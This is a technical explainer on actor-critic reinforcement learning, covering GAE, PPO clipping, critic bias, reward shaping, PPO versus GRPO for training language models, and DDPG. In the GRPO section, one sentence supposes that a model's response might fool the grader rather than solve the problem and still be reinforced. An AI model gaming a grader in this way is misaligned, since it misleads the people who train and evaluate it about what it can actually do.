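1. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45.
2. With a step size of 1, the preference for right rises by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the preference for left falls by the same amount.
3. Right now leads by 0.45, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.45), or about 0.61.

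On the first pass, the same move had a TD error of 0, so the actor learned nothing from it. If an actor started with equal preferences everywhere and went right on all three passes, the first pass would raise its probability of going right in C to 0.73. Its probability of going right in A would not change until the third pass, when a TD error of about 0.20 would raise it to 0.55. The actor's learning thus spreads back from the exit one cell at a time, as the critic's does.

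The actor should learn from these TD errors before the critic does. If the critic first adjusted its score for B all the way to 0.45, the recalculated TD error would be 0 and the actor would learn nothing from the move. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues update the actor first for this reason.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The TD error of 0.45 is more than three times the coin-tossing agent's true advantage of 0.14, because the critic's scores are still poor. Rewards from further along the episode can reduce the dependence on those scores. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors of the current move and all later ones:

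advantage estimate = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the TD error of the current move, δ₁ that of the next, and so on. This equals the blended target from the previous section minus the current state's score, so λ has the same meaning as before. At λ = 0, the estimate is the single TD error. On the second pass, the TD errors in A, B and C are 0, 0.45 and 0.5, so at λ = 1 the estimate for A is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81.

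This is the return from A minus A's score of 0, which is no coincidence. With λ at 1, the critic's later scores cancel. For an episode with three moves left, write V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the scores of the three states:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂
= (r₁ + γV₁ − V₀) + γ(r₂ + γV₂ − V₁) + γ²(r₃ − V₂)
= r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ − V₀

In this telescoping sum, each later score is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the observed return minus the first state's score. REINFORCE with a baseline uses this same quantity.

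Schulman, Moritz and colleagues tested different values of λ in simulation. In pole-balancing, with the physical parameters of the 1983 system, learning was fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98. A two-legged robot with 10 motorized joints learned to walk best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, after the equivalent of about six days of practice. In their experience, λ = 0 led to too much bias and poor performance. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, however, the intermediate value 0.96 worked only about as well as 1.

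They also distinguish λ from γ, though lowering either reduces noise in a similar way. Their tasks have an undiscounted objective, so any γ below 1 biases the actor against actions that pay off late, even with a perfect critic. A λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate. Like the corridor update above, their version of the gradient drops the theorem's extra discount on states late in the episode.

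### When a wrong critic misleads the actor

The same cancellation gives an exact account of how the critic's errors affect the actor. Write each score as the true value plus an error, with e₀ for the error in the current state and e₁, e₂ and so on for the errors in the states that follow. Collecting the errors in the GAE sum gives

−e₀ + (1 − λ)γe₁ + (1 − λ)λγ²e₂ + (1 − λ)λ²γ³e₃ + …

The first error belongs to the state where the actor chose its action, so it is the same for every action and, like a baseline, can add noise but not bias. The later errors have no effect when λ is 1. When λ is below 1, they bias the actor's updates if their weighted sum differs, on average, between actions.

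The table gives the one-step TD errors (λ = 0) for the coin-tossing agent with each of three critics. The first has correct scores, the second scores every cell 1 too high, and the third scores only A too high, also by 1.

| Move | Correct scores | Every cell 1 too high | Only A 1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left (stays in A) | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| A, right | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.96 |
| B, left | −0.14 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
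| B, right | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| C, left | −0.26 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| C, right (exit) | 0.26 | −0.74 | 0.26 |

When only A's score is inflated, going left from B looks much better than going right, and staying in A looks much less bad than leaving. The actor learns to go to A and stay there, although A never gives a reward. Training the critic further would correct the score, but slowly if the agent stays there. The target for A is then 0.9 times A's own inflated score, so with a step size of 0.5, each move against the wall lowers the score by only 5%.

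Uniform inflation has a different effect. If a constant c is added to every score, the TD error of any move that doesn't end the episode changes by

γc − c = −(1 − γ)c

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the change is −0.1, as the table shows for every move except the exit. The inflation makes these moves look slightly worse, so the actor gains nothing from it. In A and B, the change is the same for both actions, so it acts as a baseline and moving right keeps its lead of 0.09 or 0.28. An actor can therefore be drawn towards states whose scores are too high relative to other states' scores, but not towards high scores in general.

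The last move is an exception because the score after the end of an episode is fixed at 0. Nothing offsets the c in the current state's score, so the TD error falls by the full c. With c = 1, leaving from C looks worse than turning back. A critic that scores every state too high by the same amount therefore discourages the actor from finishing. For a language model with γ at 1 and λ at 0, a critic that scores everything 0.3 too high takes 0.3 off the TD error for ending the response but doesn't change the TD errors of the other tokens.

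In value flattening, the critic gives every token in a response much the same score. With γ at 1, the TD errors are then close to 0 until the last token, where the error is the reward minus the flat score. A λ below 1 shrinks that error with every token it travels back, so the end of the response gets most of the credit or blame, regardless of where the decisive step occurred.

More data doesn't solve the problem, because larger batches average out noise but not bias, as Wei and colleagues point out. Raising λ to 1 removes the bias, provided that episodes run to the end. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a common set-up that cuts experience into segments of fixed length. The critic's score at the cut then stands in for all later rewards, and it doesn't cancel even at λ = 1. Setting λ to 1 also doesn't protect against a faulty reward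 signal.

Some of a critic's errors are harmless because they don't change the actor's gradient. Sutton and colleagues and, independently, Konda and Tsitsiklis proved this for critics that score actions directly. The gradient depends on only one combination of the action values for each of the actor's parameters, so an actor with ten parameters needs only ten numbers from the critic, however many states there are. For a softmax actor like the corridor's, the critic must get the relative values of the actions in each state right, but not their overall level. Fewer errors are harmless in a critic that scores only states, because the actor compares actions using the scores of the different states they lead to.

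### Scores as shaping rewards

Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn, which is called reward shaping, but this can backfire. Suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every arrival in C. From B, going to C and then leaving is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, but shuttling between B and C forever is worth about 2.63, so the best policy is now never to leave.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move

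γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

With a potential of 0.5 for C and 0 elsewhere, moving from B to C gives 0.45 and moving back gives −0.5. A round trip is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, and going to C and then leaving is worth 0.9, the same as without the bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are optimal, and that any other bonus can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

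The TD error is the reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the critic's score as the potential. An actor that maximized the full discounted sum of TD errors would therefore have the same optimal policy whatever the critic's scores were. In a related result, Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner that scores actions makes the same updates whether it receives potential-based bonuses or has the potential added to its initial scores. The bonuses therefore act as a first guess about values and don't change the objective.

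The guarantee doesn't extend to λ below 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues interpret GAE as shaping the reward with the critic's scores and then discounting the shaped rewards more steeply, by γλ instead of γ. If the scores of the critic that inflates only A stay fixed, then with λ at 0.5 the discounted shaped rewards total 0.64 for going left from B and staying in A forever, and 0.26 for going straight to the exit. With λ at 1, the totals are −0.52 and 0.38. Moving into A brings a large shaped reward at once, and staying there brings a small negative one at every step, so the steeper discount removes most of the penalty for staying.

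The steeper discount is useful when the critic is accurate. If its scores are correct, an action's whole effect appears on average in that action's own TD error, and later TD errors add only noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues hope that approximately correct scores will also shift most of the effect into the earliest TD errors.

### Limiting each update with PPO

A gradient is only valid for small changes to the actor, and the advantages describe the actor that collected the data. Collecting data takes a lot of time and computation, so researchers would like to reuse each batch for several updates. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues found that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often changes the actor so much that it ruins performance.

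PPO makes reuse safer by limiting how much the actor can gain from any one batch. For each action in the batch it computes the ratio

ρ = probability under the current actor / probability under the actor that collected the data

and then maximizes the average of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit, and ε is often 0.2. In the corridor update above, the probability of right in B started at 0.5, so the ratio reaches its upper limit of 1.2 when the probability reaches 0.6. The single large step raised it to 0.61. Beyond 0.6, raising the probability no longer increases the objective, even on further passes over the same data.

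Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. If updates to shared parameters had accidentally lowered the probability of this good move to 0.3, the ratio would be 0.6, below the clipping range. The unclipped term would then be smaller, so the gradient would still push the probability back up.

In the 2017 paper, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They rescaled the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best alternative, a penalty on the difference between the old and new actors, averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, which was negative only because the trained actor did far worse than random on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30, but ACER,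 a more complicated algorithm, had the highest average at the end of training in 28. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes dropping clipping.

Clipping reduces the damage a wrong critic can do in one batch, but it doesn't correct the direction of the update. Suppose the limit allows a 20% increase per batch and the critic keeps overrating an action that starts with a probability of 0.5. The action's probability can rise to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.86 over three batches, and in the fourth the limit is above 1, so it has no effect. Rare actions move more slowly in absolute terms. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit for the batch at 0.012, however large its advantage.

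### How fast the critic should learn

The critic's scores always lag behind the changing actor, but this may do no harm. If the coin-tossing agent started going right every time, the old scores of 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74 would all be too low, but training on them would still teach it to go right everywhere. Stale scores do more harm when the actor's later behaviour gets worse. If an update made the actor turn back at C, training on C's old score would still teach it to go there.

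The usual answer is to let the critic learn faster than the actor. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. In a double loop, the actor waits while the critic learns its values, which is the easiest design to analyse but is impractical. In a two-timescale design, both learn at every step but the actor changes much more slowly, so the critic is evaluating an almost fixed policy and can give the actor almost fully learned values. In a single-timescale design, both learn at similar rates, as they do in most working systems.

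Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed the two-timescale design, and their later paper sets out the conditions in full. If αₖ is the actor's step size at update k and βₖ is the critic's, then:

- Σαₖ and Σβₖ must be infinite, so that learning doesn't stop too early.
- Σαₖ² and Σβₖ² must be finite, so that the noise dies away.
- Σ(αₖ/βₖ)^d must be finite for some positive d, which forces the ratio of the two step sizes towards zero.

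For example, αₖ = 1/k and βₖ = 1/k^(2/3) satisfy all three. The actor's step size is then a tenth of the critic's after a thousand updates and a hundredth of it after a million.

The theorem also assumes that the critic is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of fixed or slowly changing features, and that these features include the ones the actor's gradient depends on. Every policy the actor could adopt must give every action some probability and keep returning to every state. Under these assumptions, an actor whose critic is trained on full observed outcomes repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to points where the gradient is zero. With λ below 1, it comes only within some distance of such points, though setting λ close enough to 1 makes that distance as small as desired. A policy with zero gradient may not be optimal, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the actor stays near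 such points. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) addresses the second limitation, also for a linear critic, by giving a lower bound on the probability that the actor's parameters enter a safe region by a certain time and remain there.

Single-timescale methods have been harder to analyse because the errors of the actor and critic affect each other. Kumar and colleagues proved that such a method can come within ε of the best possible return using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², a rate no algorithm can improve on. Getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as much data, where the best previous result required a thousand times as much. The main obstacle had been noise in the critic's updates, which the new method reduces by using a form of momentum and training the critic on randomly chosen recent samples. The proof covers a finite number of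 states, assumes sufficient exploration, and requires a store of samples that keeps growing, though Kumar and colleagues expect a store of fixed size to work in practice.

Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, reached nearly the same rate with a weaker assumption about exploration, which is that some policy can get from every state to every other, even if the actor never adopts that policy. A separate, fixed policy that tries every action collects the data. The critic's step size still has to be larger than the actor's, but only by a constant factor.

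Their proof also shows how critic error limits the actor. Let the gap be the largest amount by which the actor's action values fall short of the best possible ones, let the critic error be its largest error on any action in any state, and let ω be the actor's step size. Leaving out a term that vanishes when the actor moves towards the critic's top-scoring actions,

new gap ≤ (1 − ω(1 − γ)) × old gap + 2ω/(1 − γ) × critic error

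With γ at 0.9, each update removes a fraction 0.1ω of the gap and can add up to 20ω times the critic error. These effects balance when the gap is 200 times the critic error. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 10, and a constant critic error of 0.05 is enough to make the bound meaningless. This is a worst case. The full proof works because the critic's error shrinks during training. The sample bound is just as pessimistic, growing with at least the fourteenth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.9. Hamza and Chen think this dependence can probably be improved.

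Training can converge even when the actor learns faster than the critic. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) proved this for a method that reverses the usual speeds, and found that it performed about as well as the usual one. The usual order approximates policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it, whereas the reversed order approximates value iteration, in which the critic learns the value of acting well while the actor keeps adjusting to its latest scores. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) reports a 1/ε² rate for the reversed method. It also argues for keeping the speeds apart because single-timescale methods lack a guarantee that an individual run will converge.

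None of these convergence proofs covers the large neural networks used as critics for language models, so engineers choose the ratio of the critic's learning rate to the actor's by experiment. Wei and colleagues used a ratio of 5 for simulated control tasks and 2.5 for maths problems. Both are well below the ratio of 20 that helped the terminal-using models in *T1*.

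## Choosing whether to use a critic for language models

Most teams that train language models with reinforcement learning now do so without a critic, which spares them the trouble of training one. Whether that is wise depends largely on how many responses they can generate for each update.

### What a critic costs

When a language model is the agent, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes the environment completely predictable, so all the randomness comes from the actor. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the reward usually arrives only then. If the model uses tools, the state also contains text that it didn't write, such as a command's output. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a method that excludes this text from both the actor's and the critic's updates.

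The corridor's critic is only three numbers, but a language model's critic has to process the same text as the actor. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is typically about as large as the actor. It takes up memory for its weights and for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, estimates that dropping the critic frees close to half of a run's memory. The saving in time is smaller. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), dropping the critic removes its own computation but not the main bottleneck, which is generating responses one token at a time.

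The critic's task is also hard, even apart from the value flattening described earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that a model that reasons at length may later revise or contradict what it wrote, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward.

### Replacing the critic with a group average

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO to avoid these costs. The actor writes several responses to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and the average reward serves as the baseline:

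advantage of response i = (reward of i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the actor attempts a maths problem four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average, 0.25, gives 0.75 for the successful attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same number, so a correct step in a failed attempt becomes less likely and a mistake in the successful attempt becomes more likely. Dropping the critic removes the critic's errors but leaves any errors in the reward signal. If the successful attempt fooled the grader instead of solving the problem, its tokens still get the same positive number.

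The corridor shows how such a crude signal can work. Suppose two episodes start in A. One goes right three times, for a return of 0.81, and the other bumps into the wall and then goes right three times, for a return of 0.729. Before scaling, every move in the first episode gets an advantage of 0.04 and every move in the second gets −0.04. The three moves to the right occur once in each episode, so their advantages cancel out, leaving only a penalty for the bump. Two long responses from a language model almost never differ in just one token, so there the cancellation happens only on average, over many responses. Much of the case for a critic is that it can reduce the number of responses needed.

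The actor also learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If γ were 1 in the corridor, as it usually is for language models, both episodes would return 1 and both advantages would be 0. If the actor solves a problem one time in ten, a group of four attempts will all get the same reward 66% of the time. With sixteen attempts, this falls to 19%. Shao and colleagues used 64 attempts per question. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on a number puzzle and found that larger groups made training more stable and improved accuracy.

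The group average isn't quite a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the response being judged. Wei and colleagues show that this is harmless. Without the scaling, the average update equals the true policy gradient times 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. The update therefore points in the right direction but is too short, by a quarter when there are four attempts.

### Early comparisons with PPO

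*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on competition maths problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at the common default of 0.95, but came close with λ at 1. The report still favours GRPO because PPO needs both this tuning and an extra network. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community's move away from critics began with the success of DeepSeek's model.

Three months later, researchers at ByteDance published the best-known counterexample, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 60% of the problems in the 2024 AIME. With the same starting model, GRPO had reached 47% and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, 50%. Plain PPO reached 5%.

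They then removed the changes one at a time. Without pretraining the critic, the score fell to 11%. Using the same λ for the critic and the actor gave 33%. A third change sets the actor's λ according to the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α at 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The score was 45% with a fixed λ instead. The other four changes, which don't concern the critic, each accounted for 5 to 14 points.

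These results show that a critic can be worth using in long reasoning tasks, but that a badly prepared one severely hurts performance. They don't show that the critic produced all of the 10-point lead over DAPO. One of the seven changes trains the actor to imitate its own correct answers, and without it VAPO scored 54%. The scores for GRPO and DAPO also came from earlier reports rather than new runs, and all the comparisons used a single batch size.

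### A comparison across batch sizes

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes, meaning the number of episodes used for each actor update. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. At each batch size, both methods started with the same actor and used the same actor objective. GRPO usually made 16 attempts from each prompt or starting state, while PPO made one.

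| | Simulated control | Maths | Computer terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | small network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Batch size | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Actor updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per configuration | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the actor swings a pole up and steadies it, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a jointed figure run. In both, the reward came only at the end of each episode, as it does for language models. In the terminal tasks, the model ran commands, and hidden tests of the computer's final state determined the reward.

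PPO used VAPO's formula for λ with three values of α. A larger α means less bootstrapping. At the first token of a long response, the observed return has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the advantage estimate, and the remaining weight goes to the critic's later scores. The return's weight is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. VAPO's own setting of 0.05 relies on the critic even more.

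The table gives the language models' average test scores in percent. Before training, the averages were 20.0 in maths and 18.0 on the terminal tasks.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
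| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO beats GRPO when batches are small, by up to 2.7 points in maths and 5.9 in the terminal tasks, but GRPO gains more from larger batches. Wei and colleagues count one method as leading only if the gap exceeds twice its standard error. In maths, by that criterion, GRPO overtakes the PPO variant that relies most on its critic from a batch size of 1,024, but only draws level with the other two. In the terminal tasks, all three methods tie at a batch size of 2,048.

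The control tasks show the effect of episode length more clearly because the length can change while the rest of the task stays the same. In Pendulum, GRPO outperformed PPO with α at 0.1 at batch sizes of 4 and up when episodes had 5 actions, 256 and up when they had 25, and only at 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah, GRPO compared less well with PPO at every length. With 200 actions, both PPO variants that relied less on the critic still outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 65,536.

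Relying heavily on the critic hurt performance mainly at large batch sizes. In the control tasks, which were scored from 0 to 1, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5. The critic helped in those tasks mostly by providing a good baseline, and bootstrapping added almost nothing.

A more accurate critic did not help much either. The main experiments used privileged critics, which were given the reference answer and a solution for maths problems. At the last token of a response, such a critic explained 97% of the variance in returns, compared with 53% for an ordinary one. Yet average test scores with the two critics were within 0.3 points of each other.

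### Computing time

Generating 512 responses takes roughly four times as much computing as generating 128, so a method with a critic can use less computing overall if it needs fewer responses. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α at 0.5 and a batch size of 128 scored 33.8, about the same as the 32.9 scored by GRPO with a batch size of 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 hours on an H100, a graphics processor used for training, and the GRPO run needed 342.

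The estimate leaves out the time spent pretraining the critic, about 50 hours, which served all the PPO runs in the terminal tasks. An engineer training only one model would have to add those hours, for a total of 141, still less than half of GRPO's. The estimate also leaves out the CPUs that run the simulated computers. Counting them would favour PPO, since their cost grows with the batch size.

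Once GRPO catches up with PPO, GRPO has the advantage. In the terminal tasks, it matched PPO at a batch size of 2,048 with 18% to 29% less computing time. In maths, GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 had the highest average score of any run, and every run with larger batches used more computing time.

All of these figures assume that no processor sits idle. They also come from small models, with one starting model for each kind of task, and Wei and colleagues did not vary the size of the critic. The terminal results are the least certain because they rest on one training run per configuration, so their error bars reflect repeated testing of the same trained model, not variation between training runs. Terminal and maths tasks also differ in much more than length, so the later catch-up in the terminal tasks can't be attributed to length alone.

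### Why the batch size matters

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the actor's updates. The optimizers that engineers use for language models largely ignore the length of the gradient, so what counts is how closely its direction matches that of the true policy gradient. The cosine of the angle between them measures this. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of B episodes,

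expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The alignment c is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true one. It falls below 1 when bias points the average gradient in a wrong direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from a single episode, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Increasing the batch size B reduces ν/B but doesn't change c, so c is the best alignment that any amount of data can achieve.

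For example, suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. With 100 episodes, the expected cosines are 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000 they are 0.76 and 0.85. The two methods are equal at the batch size

B = (c²ν′ − c′²ν) / (c′² − c²)

where c and ν belong to PPO and c′ and ν′ to GRPO. Here that is about 4,300. If PPO bootstraps less, its alignment moves closer to GRPO's, the denominator shrinks and the crossover moves to a larger batch. When the alignments are almost equal, both methods approach the same limit, which would explain the ties.

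Longer episodes make the policy gradient noisier because one reward applies to more actions. In the simplest version, the reward multiplies the sum of ∇ log π over all the actions. Each term in the sum has mean zero given everything before it, so when the sum is squared, the products of different terms average to zero and only the squared terms remain. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is therefore at most proportional to the number of actions. This is an upper bound for an estimator without a baseline, so it suggests the trend but doesn't predict the episode length at which one method overtakes the other.

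To test the account, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient in the control tasks from about two million episodes at each checkpoint. The formula's median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As episodes went from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO was always less aligned than GRPO, and its alignment declined further during training when it relied heavily on the critic. PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so the trade-off is only a tendency. Nobody has yet tested the account in language models, where updates often use slightly outdated data and the optimizer also changes the direction of the step.

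### GRPO outside language models

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, reached a harsher verdict on critic-free training. They ran PPO, GRPO and several simpler baselines on five standard control tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each configuration. PPO beat every method without a critic on all the tasks except CartPole, a modern version of pole-balancing. Even there, PPO often reached the maximum score before its performance collapsed, which de Oliveira and colleagues think better tuning might have prevented.

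In HalfCheetah, no critic-free method learned with γ at 1, and GRPO did best with γ at 0.9. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of early termination. In the other tasks, an episode can end early when the agent fails or succeeds, so even a single number per episode separates good behaviour from bad. Every HalfCheetah episode runs to full length, and the signal is spread over all of it.

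However, the set-up put GRPO at a disadvantage. Its groups combined episodes with different starting states, so a high return could reflect an easy start. That may be why groups of 8 did better than larger ones, the opposite of what Lian found for language models, where all the attempts in a group share a prompt. GRPO also updated only after whole episodes, while PPO updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so in a million steps PPO had about 980 rounds of updates and GRPO about 125. The results agree with Wei and colleagues' finding that critics help most in long episodes with little data, but they are weak evidence about how GRPO would perform with large batches and properly matched groups.

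### Does critic-free training still carry a value signal?

De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that critic-free methods work for language models because the models are already capable before reinforcement learning begins and their episodes have clear endings. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation. When a training program computes the actor's gradient, the terms for later tokens pass back through the network's attention layers to its internal representation of earlier text. If every step of an episode were differentiable, so that small changes always had smooth effects, this backward signal would on average equal the gradient of the value, which is how a small change to the present state would change the return. Asadulaev and colleagues conclude that training without a critic can still use information about value.

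Choosing a token is not differentiable, because a small change either leaves the choice as it was or switches it to another token. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the resulting error at each step by a constant times

√(entropy of the next token / log of the vocabulary size)

The entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is near 0 for most tokens in ordinary text, so the error should usually be small.

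A test of the idea used 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The model had to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave to the right label. Each checkpoint received a score based on the strength of the backward signal and the room left for improvement. The score's rank correlation with the actual gain from GRPO was about 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

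This is weak support for the main claim. A one-token answer has no delay between action and reward, so the test can't show that the backward signal solves the problem of delayed reward. The argument itself also has a difficulty, because in GRPO the signal that passes back through a response is the response's single advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. The grader's score enters only through that one number, so the signal can't identify the token where the response went wrong. PPO's gradient passes back through the same attention layers, so the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer GRPO even if it is right.

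### A rule for choosing

The choice depends first on whether the actor can attempt the same prompt more than once. In a live conversation with a user, it can't, so GRPO has no group to average. Groups can also waste time when episodes vary in length, because finished attempts have to wait for the slowest one. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic with one attempt per prompt, but they had to pretrain it on much more data and freeze part of its network to keep it stable. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a method that needs neither a group nor a critic and still scales to large models and long runs, so training with one attempt per prompt no longer requires a critic.

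Where repeated attempts are possible, the choice depends on the batch size the budget allows:

- For short tasks with about a thousand or more responses per update, use GRPO. It does as well as PPO and costs less.
- For long tasks with at most a few hundred episodes per update, use a critic if there is memory for it. Pretrain it, train it on observed returns, and keep the actor's λ close enough to 1 that the observed return still counts at the start of an episode. An α between 0.5 and 1.5 does this.
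- In between, or with a much larger model, run both methods briefly at the planned batch size and compare them at equal computing time, including the time to pretrain the critic.

The thresholds come from models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and longer episodes should raise them. Although VAPO did well with a critic that bootstraps heavily, such critics were the first to fall behind in maths and in the control tasks, so using one is hard to justify at any batch size without a trial.

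## Letting the actor search for what the critic scores highly

In the methods described so far, the actor tries an action and the critic then judges the outcome. In another family of methods, the critic can score actions the actor hasn't tried, as Q(s, a), and training adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the score. These methods can reuse old data, which makes them popular in robotics, where every trial takes time and wears out hardware. However, training also pushes the actor toward any action the critic overrates.

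### The deterministic policy gradient

A robot usually acts by setting numbers, such as the torque at each joint. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that even three settings for each of an arm's seven joints give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. Searching all possible actions for the highest score at every step would be too slow. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, take a small step uphill instead. Their actor outputs a single action μ(s) in each state, and its parameters follow

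∇J = average over visited states of ∇μ(s) × ∇ₐQ(s, a), taken at a = μ(s)

The first factor describes how the action changes with the actor's parameters, and the second is the slope of the score as the action changes. By the chain rule, their product is the direction that raises the score fastest. As in the ordinary policy gradient theorem, the formula needs no term for the change in which states the actor visits. Silver and colleagues also proved that the ordinary policy gradient approaches this formula as the actor's randomness shrinks to zero. Because the formula averages over states but not over actions, it can need far fewer samples when an action consists of many numbers.

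Suppose the actor's only parameter is the action, currently 1, and the critic's score for an action a is 1 − (a − 2)². The slope at 1 is 2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the action to 1.2 and raises the score from 0 to 0.36, even though the agent has never tried 1.2. If the true value were 1 − a², the same step would lower the true value from 0 to −0.44. Silver and colleagues warn that following the slope of an approximate critic may not increase the true value. They describe a class of critics that preserves the true gradient, but neural-network critics don't generally belong to it.

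### DDPG and soft actor-critic

Lillicrap and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks and called the result deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. It repeats six steps:

1. The actor outputs an action, and the program adds random noise so that the agent explores.
2. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a large store of past experience.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each stored move: reward + γ × Q′(next state, μ′(next state)). Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and actor, known as target networks.
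4. The critic's scores move towards the targets.
5. The actor's parameters move up the slope of the critic's score in the stored states.
6. The target networks move a small fraction of the way towards the current critic and actor.

Old data remain usable because the target depends on what the current actor would do next, not on what an earlier version did. Learning from another policy's data is called off-policy learning. The target networks keep the targets from shifting with every update, and without them DDPG did very poorly in many tasks. With them, it learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks using the same settings, and in some runs it beat a planner with full access to the simulated physics. On simple tasks, the critic's scores matched the returns in test episodes. The scores were less accurate on harder tasks, though the actor still learned good behaviour.

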